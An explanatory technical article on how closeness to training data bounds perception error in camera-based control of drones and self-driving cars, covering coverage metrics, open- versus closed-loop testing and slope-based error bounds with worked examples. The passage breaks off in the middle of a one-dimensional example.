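# Training-data coverage as a safety condition for vision-based control of drones and self-driving cars

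## What does it mean for a vision system to operate within its training data?

Many drones and self-driving cars use cameras to work out where they are. A learned model, usually a neural network, turns each camera image into a few numbers, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, and a control program uses those numbers to steer. Engineers fit the model to training data, a finite collection of images for which they know the right answers. The model is usually accurate on images that resemble the training data and unreliable on images that do not, so safety depends partly on whether the vehicle, once it is operating on its own, stays in situations that the data covers. Since 2019, researchers in control theory have tried to answer that question with proofs, for vehicles simple enough to allow them.

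### The control loop

Control engineers describe a car by its state, the numbers that, together with the steering, determine how it will move next. For a car that has to keep to the middle of its lane with a single dashboard camera, *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) uses four numbers: the car's lateral offset from the lane centreline, its heading angle, and the rate at which each changes. The state leaves out forward speed because the model treats it as a constant of about 20 metres per second. In Lee's system, which drove in a racing simulator, a neural network extracts only the offset and heading from the image. A Kalman filter then estimates the two rates by combining successive measurements with a model of the car's motion.

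The perception map is the function that turns an image into an estimate of part of the state. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, call it a "virtual sensor", since the camera and the learned function together act as an instrument that measures position with some error. The perception error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. A controller then uses the estimates to choose a steering angle that keeps the car on a reference trajectory, which is a path together with its timing. For the example car, this is the lane centreline at constant speed. For a drone, it may be a series of waypoints, each with an arrival time.

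Suppose the car is 30 centimetres to the right of the centreline. From the camera image, the perception map estimates an offset of 10 centimetres, which is 20 centimetres too low. The controller computes a steering angle for the estimated offset, so the car turns left more gently than it should. A hundredth of a second later, in Lee's model, the cycle starts again with an image from the car's new position. If the perception map is accurate there, the next commands correct the car's course. If the estimate is always 20 centimetres too low, the car settles about 20 centimetres off centre. If the error grows as the car moves away from the centre, the car may never return. Small angles matter because a car that travels at 20 metres per second and points two degrees away from the lane direction moves sideways by about 70 centimetres every second.

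### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a perception map is to withhold some of the recorded images from training, run the map on them and average the errors. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the model's estimates don't affect the next image. In closed-loop operation, the estimates steer the car, so each error affects where it goes and what the camera records next. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which score a model on states that an expert driver reached, from closed-loop tests, which score it on states that the model itself brought about.

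If a careful human driver collects the images for the example car and never strays more than 30 centimetres from the centreline, a test set from the same drives contains no images from beyond that distance either. The perception map may have an average error of 3 centimetres on this test set, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the map is on an image taken a metre off centre, with a lane marking under the bonnet. In closed loop, a run of errors in one direction or a gust of wind can push the car that far off centre. *OPTED* (2026), a study of how to retrain driving models, describes the same process for models that imitate human drivers, whose errors can compound until the vehicle is in states that the demonstrations cover poorly.

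*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the difference can be for one ordinary manoeuvre, a turn at a junction. It tested driving models that score highly on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a model plans four seconds of driving from one recorded frame. The frames lie on or near the human driver's route, and the model's errors cannot move the test away from it. On the turns in NAVSIM, the plans of four models succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of cases. When the same models drove through turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the scoring rule was more lenient. Because the two tests used different turns and different scoring, the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of feedback. A narrower comparison in the same paper comes closer. When one model planned from positions on the recorded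 human drive inside a junction, the point two seconds ahead on its plan lay outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames. When that model drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12 per cent.

Feedback can also remove errors. Gao and colleagues started cars 25 metres before a junction with small deliberate offsets, and the models had corrected those in heading and speed by 10 metres from the entry. Most models also steer a drifting car back on straight roads. Whether an error grows or dies out depends on the vehicle, the controller and the place, none of which is part of a test on stored images.

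Open-loop scores can still be informative. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found that the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant rank correlation with closed-loop performance (−0.36 over seven methods). NAVSIM's composite score, which penalises collisions and departures from the road, reached 0.90 over eight methods. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran 82 variants of a driving model in the simulator CARLA and obtained correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 for two older measures, which had been chosen because they seemed to predict driving. The paper's own measure, which gives more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. The 0.90 result rests on only eight methods, and even a strong correlation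 only indicates which of two models probably drives better, not whether either keeps the car near its training data.

A low average perception error can also hide a single error that makes the controller fail. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example with a single state variable that diverges without control. The perception map is exact throughout an interval except at one point, where it returns zero. The reference trajectory stays inside the interval but passes through this point. The false reading there sends the system to the edge of the interval, where perception fails completely, and the system then diverges, even though the average error inside the interval is zero. The example is artificial, but it shows why proofs in this field bound the largest perception error rather than the average.

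### Modular and end-to-end systems

The example car is modular, with one component that estimates position from the image and a separate controller that turns the estimate into a steering angle. An end-to-end policy is a single learned function from image to command, with no explicit estimate of position. The networks in *PoSafeNet* (2026), for instance, take a front-view image and return a control command. Other end-to-end models, including those Gao and colleagues tested, return a short planned path, which an ordinary controller then follows. Dean and Recht place their approach between end-to-end policies and older systems in which engineers build the camera's calibrated properties into a physical model. They use physics to model the vehicle's motion and learn only the relationship between image and position from data.

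The mathematical results concern modular systems because the output of a perception map has a true value, in metres or degrees, against which engineers can measure its error. The controller receives this error as it would that of any imperfect instrument, and control theory has long had tools for calculating how far a sensor error of a given size can push a vehicle. For an end-to-end policy, it is unclear which error to limit, because its command can differ from what the human driver did and still be perfectly good.

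This limits how far the driving benchmarks apply to the modular car. Nearly all the evidence above on open-loop and closed-loop tests comes from end-to-end models, which can fail for reasons unrelated to position estimates. For example, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan may closely match the recorded positions and still be hard for a controller to follow. The mechanism, in which the vehicle's own errors determine which images it must handle next, carries over to the modular car, but the percentages do not.

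### The safety condition in two halves

Dean and colleagues divide their argument into two statements. The first, "Closeness implies generalization," is that the estimates are good near the training data, provided the perception error changes only gradually as the state changes. The second, "Generalization implies closeness," is that a suitable controller keeps the vehicle near the training data while the estimates are good, provided the reference trajectory also runs near that data. They believed their result was the first guarantee of its kind for a vision-based control system.

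The argument looks circular because each statement assumes the other's conclusion. Whether that is a problem depends on whether each round adds less deviation than the one before. If the example car strays 10 centimetres further from its data than planned, its estimates become somewhat worse, which makes it stray somewhat more. If the extra amount is at most 4 centimetres, the next round adds at most 1.6, the one after that 0.64, and the total never exceeds about 17 centimetres. If the extra amount can be 12 centimetres, each round may add more than the last and the argument gives no limit, though the car might still be fine. The formal guarantee expresses this comparison as an inequality.

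This work defines "safe" narrowly, as staying within a stated distance of the intended path or out of a region that the vehicle's designers have ruled out. *PoSafeNet* requires the car to stay within a fixed distance of the centreline, and Lee's controller uses a limit of two metres on either side. Lee's earlier lane-keeping system, in *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), kept the lateral error below half a metre in every simulated case. These limits cover only the car's position relative to its path, so a car can meet them and still hit a pedestrian who steps into the lane.

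One advantage of this narrow definition is that perception need not be perfect to satisfy it. In Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that the estimates only have to be accurate enough that their errors do not endanger anyone. The article compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can obey the limit by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below it. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for a car that steers by camera. The speedometer has the same margin of error at every speed, but the error of a perception map may grow as the car leaves its training data, which is when the car needs the margin.

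### Variables and metrics

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is dissimilar from the training data. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note that the term has no generally accepted precise definition, and they separate two ideas it often mixes. A distributional shift is a change in the whole population of inputs, as when a drone trained only on daytime images flies at night. A model's domain of competence is the set of inputs on which its individual predictions can be trusted. A model can leave its domain of competence without any distributional shift, because a finite sample may contain too few examples of a rare situation. Training-data coverage relates more closely to the domain of competence, since it concerns particular states and images.

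Whether an input is similar to the training data depends on which properties we compare. Suppose that the training images show the road from every position across the lane, always with the car pointing straight ahead. The example car never leaves its training data if we compare only lateral offset. If we also compare heading, a car that points five degrees to the left is outside the data, even though its position is covered. Dean and Recht encountered this problem with a simulated car. The reference trajectory lay inside the region of positions that they had sampled, but a perception map that averages over similar training images still lost track of the car because the sampling had neglected heading. Light and weather raise the same difficulty, since a real road looks different at dusk even from the same position and heading. The basic model of Dean and colleagues excludes these effects by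 assuming that the image depends only on the car's state.

The variables also need a common scale, or metric. Suppose the nearest training image was taken on the centreline with the car pointing straight ahead, and that one car is now half a metre to the side while another is on the centreline but points five degrees away. The two cars are equally far from the training image if ten degrees count as much as one metre, but the rotated car is five times further away if two degrees do. The images don't determine which scale is right, but experiments give hints. Gao and colleagues rotated cars by four degrees at the entry to a junction, and three models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed, each on only one side. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The shift was small, and the experiment measured failed turns rather than perception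 errors, but a metric that gave heading little weight would be a poor one for junctions.

Sinha and colleagues note that distances between images are hard to model because images have many dimensions, and that many methods therefore compare features extracted by a network instead. Using those features is still a choice of variables. Comparing pixels directly can also be a poor guide to how far a car has moved. A shadow across the road can change a large share of the pixels while the car stands still, and a car can move some way along a plain stretch of asphalt with hardly any change in the image. A claim that a car operates within its training data is therefore definite only if it specifies the variables, the metric and the distance that still counts as near.

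## How is coverage measured for a single position and for a whole trajectory?

Suppose a drone with a downward-facing camera has recorded five training images over a flat yard, at the positions (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), in metres. Its height and orientation are fixed and the lighting is constant, so its horizontal position alone determines the image. The variables are the two coordinates, and the obvious metric is straight-line distance. Even in this simple case, several measures of coverage are reasonable, and they can give different rankings of how well the data covers each position.

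### A single position

The nearest-point distance is the distance from the current state $x$ to the closest of the $N$ training states $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$d(x) = \min_{1 \le i \le N} \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

For a drone at (2.4, 0.3), the closest training position is (2, 0). It is 0.4 metres away along one axis and 0.3 along the other, so the straight-line distance is 0.5 metres. The double bars stand for whichever metric the engineer chooses. Dean and colleagues mostly use the largest difference along any one axis, which would give 0.4 metres.

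This measure relies on a single training example, which may be mislabelled. If the drone's positioning sensor was off by half a metre for the image labelled (2, 0), the perception map learned a wrong answer for that image, and the distance does not reflect the error. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2021), Knuth, Chou and colleagues apply the same measure to a learned model of how a robot moves. When they decide where to trust the model, they leave out training points where its error exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. This removes points the model failed to fit, but a flexible network can fit a wrong label exactly, and such a point would pass the filter.

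Dean and Recht use a weighted count of nearby training images:

$$s_T(z) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \kappa\!\left(\frac{\rho(z_t, z)}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the current image, $z_0, \dots, z_T$ are the training images, and $\rho$ is a distance between two images. The kernel $\kappa$ turns each distance into a weight between 0 and 1, which is zero beyond a cut-off distance $\gamma$, called the bandwidth. The perception map estimates position as the average of the recorded training positions, weighted by $\kappa$, and $s_T(z)$ is the sum of the weights. When this sum is zero, no training position contributes to the estimate, and the map returns zero regardless of where the vehicle is.

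To compare the two measures on the yard, we use distance between positions in place of distance between images, with a bandwidth of 1 metre and a weight that falls linearly from 1 at zero distance to 0 at 1 metre. At (4, 0.3), one training point is 0.3 metres away and the rest are more than a metre away, so the count is 0.7. At (2.4, 0.3), two training points are in range, at 0.5 and 0.67 metres, so the count is 0.83. Position (4, 0.3) is therefore better covered by nearest-point distance, but (2.4, 0.3) is better covered by the count. If the recorded positions are noisy, the second neighbour helps because averaging cancels part of the noise. In Dean and Recht's error bound, the noise term shrinks roughly with the square root of the count.

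The count has the opposite weakness, because duplicate frames raise it. If the drone hovers over (4, 0) until the camera has saved 20 frames, the count at (4, 0.3) rises from 0.7 to 14, though the frames add no information about the rest of the yard. Part of the increase is justified if each frame comes with a new position reading whose error is independent of the others, because the extra readings reduce the noise. Copying one frame 20 times raises the count just as much without reducing the noise. Large robot datasets contain such repetition. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) cites evidence that collecting more demonstrations can add redundancy and even make the resulting policy worse, although every demonstration succeeds at its task.

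The count also depends on the bandwidth. The position (5.2, 0) is 1.2 metres from the nearest training point and has a count of zero. Increasing the bandwidth to 2 metres raises its count to 0.4.

A compromise is to measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest training point. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) uses this distance to describe how a sample fills the neighbourhood of a point. Setting $k = 2$ prevents one stray training point from making a position look covered, but the 20 hovering frames can still do so for any $k$ up to 20.

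Researchers who evaluate image generators have a similar problem, and *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) addresses it with two metrics. Density rises when generated images fall where real ones are tightly packed, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, so extra copies in the same place do not raise it. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

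### A region

The covering radius extends the nearest-point distance to a region $D$ by taking its largest value there:

$$h(D) = \sup_{x \in D}\; \min_{1 \le i \le N} \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

("Sup" means the maximum, or the smallest upper bound if there is no maximum.) This distance is also the smallest radius at which discs around the training points cover the region. Knuth and colleagues call it dispersion. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, call it fill distance and compute it over a finite pool of candidate points.

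In the strip of yard where the first coordinate runs from 0 to 4 metres and the second from 0 to 0.3, the worst-covered positions lie on the far edge, midway between two training points, and the covering radius is 0.58 metres. If the first coordinate runs to 5.2 metres instead, the strip's far corner becomes the worst-covered position and the covering radius rises to 1.24 metres.

A covering radius is therefore informative only for a specified region. Knuth and colleagues define their region as all points within a chosen distance of selected training points, so its covering radius can never exceed that distance, however few the data are. A small radius doesn't show that the region includes the places where the vehicle has to go, which their planner checks separately.

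The number of points needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dean and colleagues calculate that a grid covering a ball of radius $r$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) used 250,000 training images for a simulated car, sampled evenly over its position, its heading and the positions of five obstacles. They still estimated a covering radius of 0.69, in units that mix lengths with an angle. A grid of 250,000 points over eight variables has fewer than five values along each axis.

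### A reference trajectory

A vehicle that follows a planned path does not need data everywhere. The reference coverage distance, $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, applies the same maximum to the points of the reference trajectory alone:

$$r_{\mathrm{ref}} = \max_{k}\; \min_{1 \le i \le N} \lVert x^{\mathrm{ref}}_k - x_i \rVert$$

where $x^{\mathrm{ref}}_k$ is the reference state at time step $k$. Suppose the drone is to fly through five reference positions over the yard.

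| Reference position (m) | Nearest training position (m) | Distance (m) | Weighted count, bandwidth 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| (1, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| (2.4, 0.3) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| (4, 0.3) | (4, 0) | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| (5.2, 0) | (4, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |

The mean distance is 0.52 metres, and four of the five positions lie within 0.6 metres of a training point. But the last position raises $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to 1.2 metres.

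The list of reference positions should include every step at which the controller uses an image. At (1.5, 0.3), halfway between two training points, the distance is 0.58 metres, more than at the listed positions on either side. This doesn't change the result for this flight, because the last position is much farther from the training data. But if the flight ended at (4, 0.3), the largest distance would be 0.5 metres over the four listed positions and 0.58 metres over the full path.

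The formula finds the nearest training point separately for each step, so neighbouring steps can use points from different training runs. The images at (0, 0) and (1, 0) might come from one flight, those at (2, 0) and (3, 0) from a second flight in the opposite direction, and the one at (4, 0) from a third that crossed the line at a right angle. $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same as if one flight had recorded all five. The proof by Dean and colleagues explicitly allows this, since it pairs each time step with an arbitrary training point. Dean and Recht used the same freedom when they trained on circles and then had the vehicle follow an ellipse.

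This works because their perception map treats each image independently. Other vision systems, such as simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), also use earlier images. A SLAM system builds a map as it travels and starts each position estimate from the previous frame. When Dean and Recht tested one on a grid of positions, they had to specify the order of the visits because it affected the estimates. The distance to the nearest training point doesn't account for that order.

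Other fields compare whole trajectories. *DiscoDemo* (2026), a study of demonstrations for robot arms, resamples each trajectory to 64 steps and describes the motion in each dimension with eight numbers that capture its shape but omit its average position. Across seven ways of generating data, this measure of the whole dataset's coverage correlated with the trained robot's success at least as closely as the variety of motions from one starting point did. The measure would work poorly for a perception map because it would treat two flights of the same shape ten metres apart as identical, although the camera sees different ground. It might also count a flight that joined halves of two earlier flights as new, although the data already covers both halves.

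### Why a guarantee needs the maximum

Suppose tests have shown that the drone's perception error is small within 0.6 metres of a training point, and nothing is known about the error farther away. The first four reference positions are within that distance, but the fifth is not, so the position estimate there could be wrong by any amount. The controller may act on that estimate, and every later step starts from wherever the drone ends up. Small errors at the first four positions do not prevent this, just as accurate estimates elsewhere did not help in Dean and Recht's example of a map that fails at a single point.

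The mean distance can also fall while the danger stays the same. If the drone first flies through 95 more positions, each 0.3 metres from a training point, the mean falls to 0.31 metres and 99 per cent of the flight lies within 0.6 metres of the data. The flight still ends at (5.2, 0), and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is still 1.2 metres.

Climaco and Garcke found a matching pattern in regression, in work mainly on predicting molecular properties. They chose training points one at a time, always taking the candidate farthest from those already chosen, which keeps the covering radius small. This greatly reduced the largest prediction error compared with other selection methods, but it did not always reduce the average error much compared with random selection. Their result supports using a maximum distance to control a maximum error, although they were not studying feedback.

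The drawback is that one gap determines the whole result. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) considers an even stricter measure, the ratio of how often a system meets each situation in use to how often it met that situation in training. A single visit to an unseen situation makes the largest ratio infinite. The paper therefore replaces the maximum with the probability of reaching any poorly covered situation, and uses it to bound the error in the predicted average reward. This may be enough where occasional failures are acceptable, although the paper does not claim that the probability can be determined from a finite dataset. Distance is less sensitive to small gaps than a ratio of visits, because a drone that passes 10 centimetres from a training point contributes a distance of only 10 centimetres.

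### State, pixels or learned features

Engineers can calculate $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ before the vehicle moves because the reference is a list of states, but they usually have no images from the planned path yet. During operation, the camera supplies an image but the true state is unknown, and the only available estimate of it may come from the perception map whose reliability is in question. A distance between images can be calculated without that estimate.

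Dean and Recht defined $\rho$ as the straight-line distance between the raw pixel values of two images. Each image had 300 by 400 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 360,000 numbers. The bandwidth was 25,000 for the drone and about 16,700 for the car, which correspond to typical differences of about 42 and 28 per colour value, if those values use the usual 0 to 255 scale. Dean and Recht also tried features from a pretrained image-recognition network, blurred images and edge filters, and saw no benefit. This result may not carry over to real roads, because their simulated images depended only on the vehicle's pose and so had no changes in light or weather that better features could filter out.

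Distances in the two spaces are related if the scene is well behaved. Let $g$ be the function by which the camera turns a position $y$ into an image, and $h$ the inverse function from image to position. Dean and Recht assume two constants, $L_g$ and $L_h$, such that

$$\rho(g(y), g(y')) \le L_g \lVert y - y' \rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert h(z) - h(z') \rVert \le L_h\, \rho(z, z')$$

Under the first inequality, a small movement changes the image only a little. If it holds, each image along the drone's reference is within $1.2\,L_g$ of some training image. Under the second, similar images come from nearby positions. This fails if the yard has identical paving stones, because two distant positions then produce the same image. Dean and Recht consider it reasonable to assume that each camera pose gives a unique image when the scene has enough visible features, but they note that $L_h$ is hard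 to measure.

The choice of state variables depends on what the model has to learn. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which learns how a quadrotor moves, leaves absolute position out of its coverage score because the next movement depends mainly on velocity, attitude, rotation rate and control input. A perception map that has to report position would need position in its score. Knuth and colleagues include the control input in their distance because their model predicts the effect of that input. Chou and colleagues include the positions of obstacles because these change the image even when the car stands still.

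A robot's state alone does not always show whether conditions are familiar. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses camera images to estimate how far a robot's predicted motion may be wrong. A version without the images, which used only velocity and action, could not distinguish familiar ground from unfamiliar ground and planned equally slow movement on both.

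### Scaling the axes

A distance that combines a car's position and heading needs an exchange rate between metres and radians. One choice is

$$d = \sqrt{\Delta p^2 + w^2\, \Delta\theta^2}$$

where $\Delta p$ is the difference in position in metres, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in heading in radians, and $w$ says how many metres one radian is worth. Suppose training image A comes from 0.5 metres to the side of the car with the same heading, and image B from only 0.1 metres away with a heading that differs by 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. If $w$ is 1, A is 0.5 metres away and B is 0.32, so B is nearest. If $w$ is 3, A is still at 0.5 but B is at 0.91, and A is nearest. The order changes at a weight of about 1.6 metres per radian. An engineer who records heading in degrees and applies no weight at all has in effect chosen a weight of 57.

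Geometry gives a rough guide to choosing $w$. A small turn of $\Delta\theta$ moves a lane marking $\ell$ metres ahead about as far across the image as a sideways step of $\ell\,\Delta\theta$ metres would. So $w = 3$ is reasonable for a marking 3 metres ahead but far too small for a building 50 metres ahead, and most road images contain both.

A common alternative is to scale each variable by its range in the data. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps each variable's 1st and 99th percentiles to 0 and 1 and clips everything outside, so that a few extreme values do not stretch the axis. This is sensible for comparing two datasets, as the paper does, but it has two drawbacks for a vehicle. If a car drove almost straight throughout training, its headings span a tiny range, and rescaling gives each degree a very large weight, whether or not the perception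 map is sensitive to heading. Clipping would also move a heading far outside the data to the edge of the axis, where it would look covered.

### Variables left out

With the scales of the other variables fixed, adding a variable can increase the distance between two states but never reduce it. Leaving one out therefore often makes the data look denser, and never sparser. Suppose a car replaces the drone in the yard, all five training images show it with heading zero, and the reference has it turning at (1, 0.3) with a heading of 0.4 radians. By position alone, the nearest training point is 0.3 metres away. With heading included at 3 metres per radian, it is 1.24 metres away. The position was among the best covered on the path, but it is now less well covered than (5.2, 0).

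*Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes each moving obstacle around a robot by its distance, direction, speed and heading, divides the range of each variable into bins, and counts how many combinations of bins contain data. The share of combinations with data was close to 100 per cent for up to three variables, but fell to 62 per cent for all four.

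A measure that includes every variable but treats each one separately can miss gaps in how they combine. *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (2026) divides each variable's range into 20 bins, finds the share of bins with at least one sample, and averages the shares. Only 17 episodes were enough to score at least 88 per cent in every main group of variables. But for two variables, 20 samples along the diagonal of a 20-by-20 grid would score 100 per cent because they occupy every bin on both axes, even though they fill only 20 of the 400 cells.

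Training only on safe driving can leave gaps in the steering commands that the data covers. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) used training data for a simulated car-like vehicle that excluded every run ending in failure. The recorded positions were densest near the obstacle, where accuracy matters most, but the steering commands there hardly varied because only a few avoid a collision. A coverage map of position alone would show this area as well covered, even though the model had almost no evidence of what other steering commands would do there.

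## Why does closeness to training data limit the error of the vision system?

Closeness to the training data limits the error only if the error changes gradually as the vehicle moves. Otherwise, a perception map could be exact on all five images of the yard and still be wrong by ten metres at a point one centimetre from where one of them was taken. That the error changes gradually is an assumption about the scene as well as the network. Dean and colleagues stated this assumption in 2019 in a form that allows small jumps in the error and still gives a usable bound.

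### The local error bound

Let $e(x)$ be the perception error at state $x$. The error has a slope bound $S$ within a validity radius $r$ of the training state $x_i$ if

$$\lVert e(x) - e(x_i) \rVert \le S\, \lVert x - x_i \rVert \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x - x_i \rVert \le r$$

If $S$ is 0.2, moving half a metre away from the training point changes the error by at most 10 centimetres. A bound on the error itself follows in two steps. The error at $x$ equals the error at $x_i$ plus the change between them, so its size is at most the sum of the two sizes. The slope bound then limits the change:

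$$\lVert e(x) \rVert \le \lVert e(x_i) \rVert + \lVert e(x) - e(x_i) \rVert \le \lVert e(x_i) \rVert + S\, \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

The inequality holds for every training point within $r$ of the vehicle, so an engineer can use whichever point gives the smallest bound. This is usually the nearest point, but a slightly more distant one is better if the map's error there is much lower. No training point has an error above the training error $R_0$, so if the nearest training point is within $r$, the perception error is at most $R_0$ plus $S$ times the distance to that point.

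Suppose the map in the yard has an error of 5 centimetres on each of the five training images, with $S = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$ metres. At (2.4, 0.3), which is 0.5 metres from the nearest training point, the error is at most 15 centimetres. At (5.2, 0), the lemma gives no bound, because the nearest training point is 1.2 metres away and the slope bound is assumed only within 0.6 metres of a training point. The error there could therefore exceed the 29 centimetres that the formula would give for a distance of 1.2 metres.

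If a map ignores the camera and always returns (2, 0), its error changes by exactly one metre for every metre the drone moves, so $S$ is 1. A map that copies the position of the nearest training point also has $S = 1$. A value well below 1 therefore means that the network has learned how the image changes between training points. A value of 0 means only that the error is constant near each point. For example, the lane-keeping car whose estimate was always 20 centimetres too low would have $S = 0$ and $R_0 = 0.2$ metres.

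Dean and colleagues use the inequality to define a safe set, the states in which the perception error is provably no larger than a chosen tolerance $E$:

$$X(E) = \bigcup_i \left\{ x : \lVert x - x_i \rVert \le r \ \text{ and } \ \lVert e(x_i) \rVert + S\,\lVert x - x_i \rVert \le E \right\}$$

In the yard, the safe set is a collection of discs around the training points. The radius of each disc is $(E - \lVert e(x_i) \rVert)/S$ or $r$, whichever is smaller. With a tolerance of 13 centimetres, the discs have a radius of 0.4 metres and leave gaps between neighbouring training points. At 15 centimetres, neighbouring discs just meet. Above 17 centimetres, the discs stop growing because $r$ limits them. If the error at (2, 0) were 20 centimetres, that point would contribute no disc at any of these tolerances. The safe set therefore covers less area around training points whose images the map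 fits badly, whereas the nearest-point distance doesn't account for fit. Wrong labels can't be found from the safe set, because the engineer calculates $e(x_i)$ from the recorded position.

The slope bound is weaker than the more familiar Lipschitz condition because it limits the change in error only between each state and a training point, rather than between every pair of states. With $S = 0.2$, the error could jump from 0 to 8 centimetres at half a metre from the training point, because the limit there is 10 centimetres. A Lipschitz condition would rule out any jump.

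### Estimating the slope bound

The training set alone is not enough to determine $S$. If a flexible network fits all five yard images perfectly, the error is zero at every training point, and so is the slope of the error between any two of them. An estimate of $S$ from these slopes would be 0, even if the network's estimate halfway between two points is off by a metre. The network's weights are not enough either, because $S$ also depends on how the view changes as the camera moves.

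Dean and colleagues therefore collect a second dataset. Around each training point $x_i$, they take $N$ further samples within the radius $r$, with the true state recorded for each, and keep the steepest slope:

$$\hat S_i = \max_{j} \frac{\lVert e(x_j) - e(x_i) \rVert}{\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert}$$

The estimate of $S$ is the largest $\hat S_i$ over all training points. It can only be too low, since a steeper slope may lie between the samples. Proposition 3.2 of the paper adds a margin:

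$$S_i \le \hat S_i \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

Here $S_i$ is the true steepest slope around $x_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the covering radius of the extra samples, so every state in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of one of these samples. $L$ is an assumed Lipschitz constant for the error throughout the ball, and $\tau$ is an assumed distance from the training point beyond which the steepest slope must occur.

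The proof compares the state with the steepest slope to the nearest sample, which is at most $\varepsilon$ away. The error changes by at most $L\varepsilon$ between them. The slope at the sample is at most $\hat S_i$, and the sample is at most $\varepsilon$ farther from the training point than the steepest state is. Dividing by the distance from the training point to the steepest state, which is at least $\tau$, gives the formula.

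If the observed slope is 0.2, the samples cover the ball to within 5 centimetres, $\tau = 0.3$ metres and $L = 0.5$, the corrected slope is 0.32. It rises to 0.55 if $\tau$ is only 0.1 metres, and to 0.57 if $\tau$ stays at 0.3 metres but $L$ is 2. None of these changes would be visible in the samples.

The correction also bounds $S_i$ with $L$, which is harder to estimate. $L$ limits the slope between all pairs of states, including pairs that contain the training point, so it is at least as large as $S_i$. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz condition is the stronger one and that estimating its constant takes further smoothness assumptions. Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate in general. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out for noisy simulations that a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole space. Unless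 the samples include every possible input, they can give a lower confidence bound but no upper one. The lower bound approaches the true constant as samples accumulate, but an engineer with a fixed dataset cannot tell how close it is.

A statistical estimate of the steepest slope can exceed the steepest slope observed. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one for models of a system's motion. The method takes the steepest slope in each of many random batches of data pairs, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and uses the distribution's finite upper end as the estimate. The theory behind the fit applies only if the maxima have a limiting distribution, as *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) states. A narrow spike in the error that none of the pairs touches also has no effect on the fit. *Safe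 Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a similar worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point and the samples have to fall close to it.

Other researchers bound the error directly instead of estimating slopes. Chou and colleagues use a validation set, drawn independently from the same region as the training data, to obtain a bound that holds with high probability inside a trusted domain, the set of states in which they rely on the map. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, reduce each image to a few numbers and measure how far these are from the values predicted from the true state. They then fit a polynomial in the state that stays as low as possible while covering the measured errors, with a penalty for any error it fails to cover. They consider this bound most reliable near the data used to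 fit it. In their view, Lipschitz-type bounds can be rigorous but typically make the controller's safety margins too large or too irregular. The polynomial is easier to use, but the fit does not guarantee that it covers the errors between the measured points.

### A single bad point

Measuring the average error on fresh images would avoid these worst-case constants. A worked version of the one-dimensional example from Dean and Recht shows how a map whose average error is zero can still fail under feedback. Suppose a position $x$ grows by 20 per cent at every step unless a control input $u$ counteracts it:

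$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = 0.5\,x^{\mathrm{ref}}_k - 0.7\,\hat x_k$$

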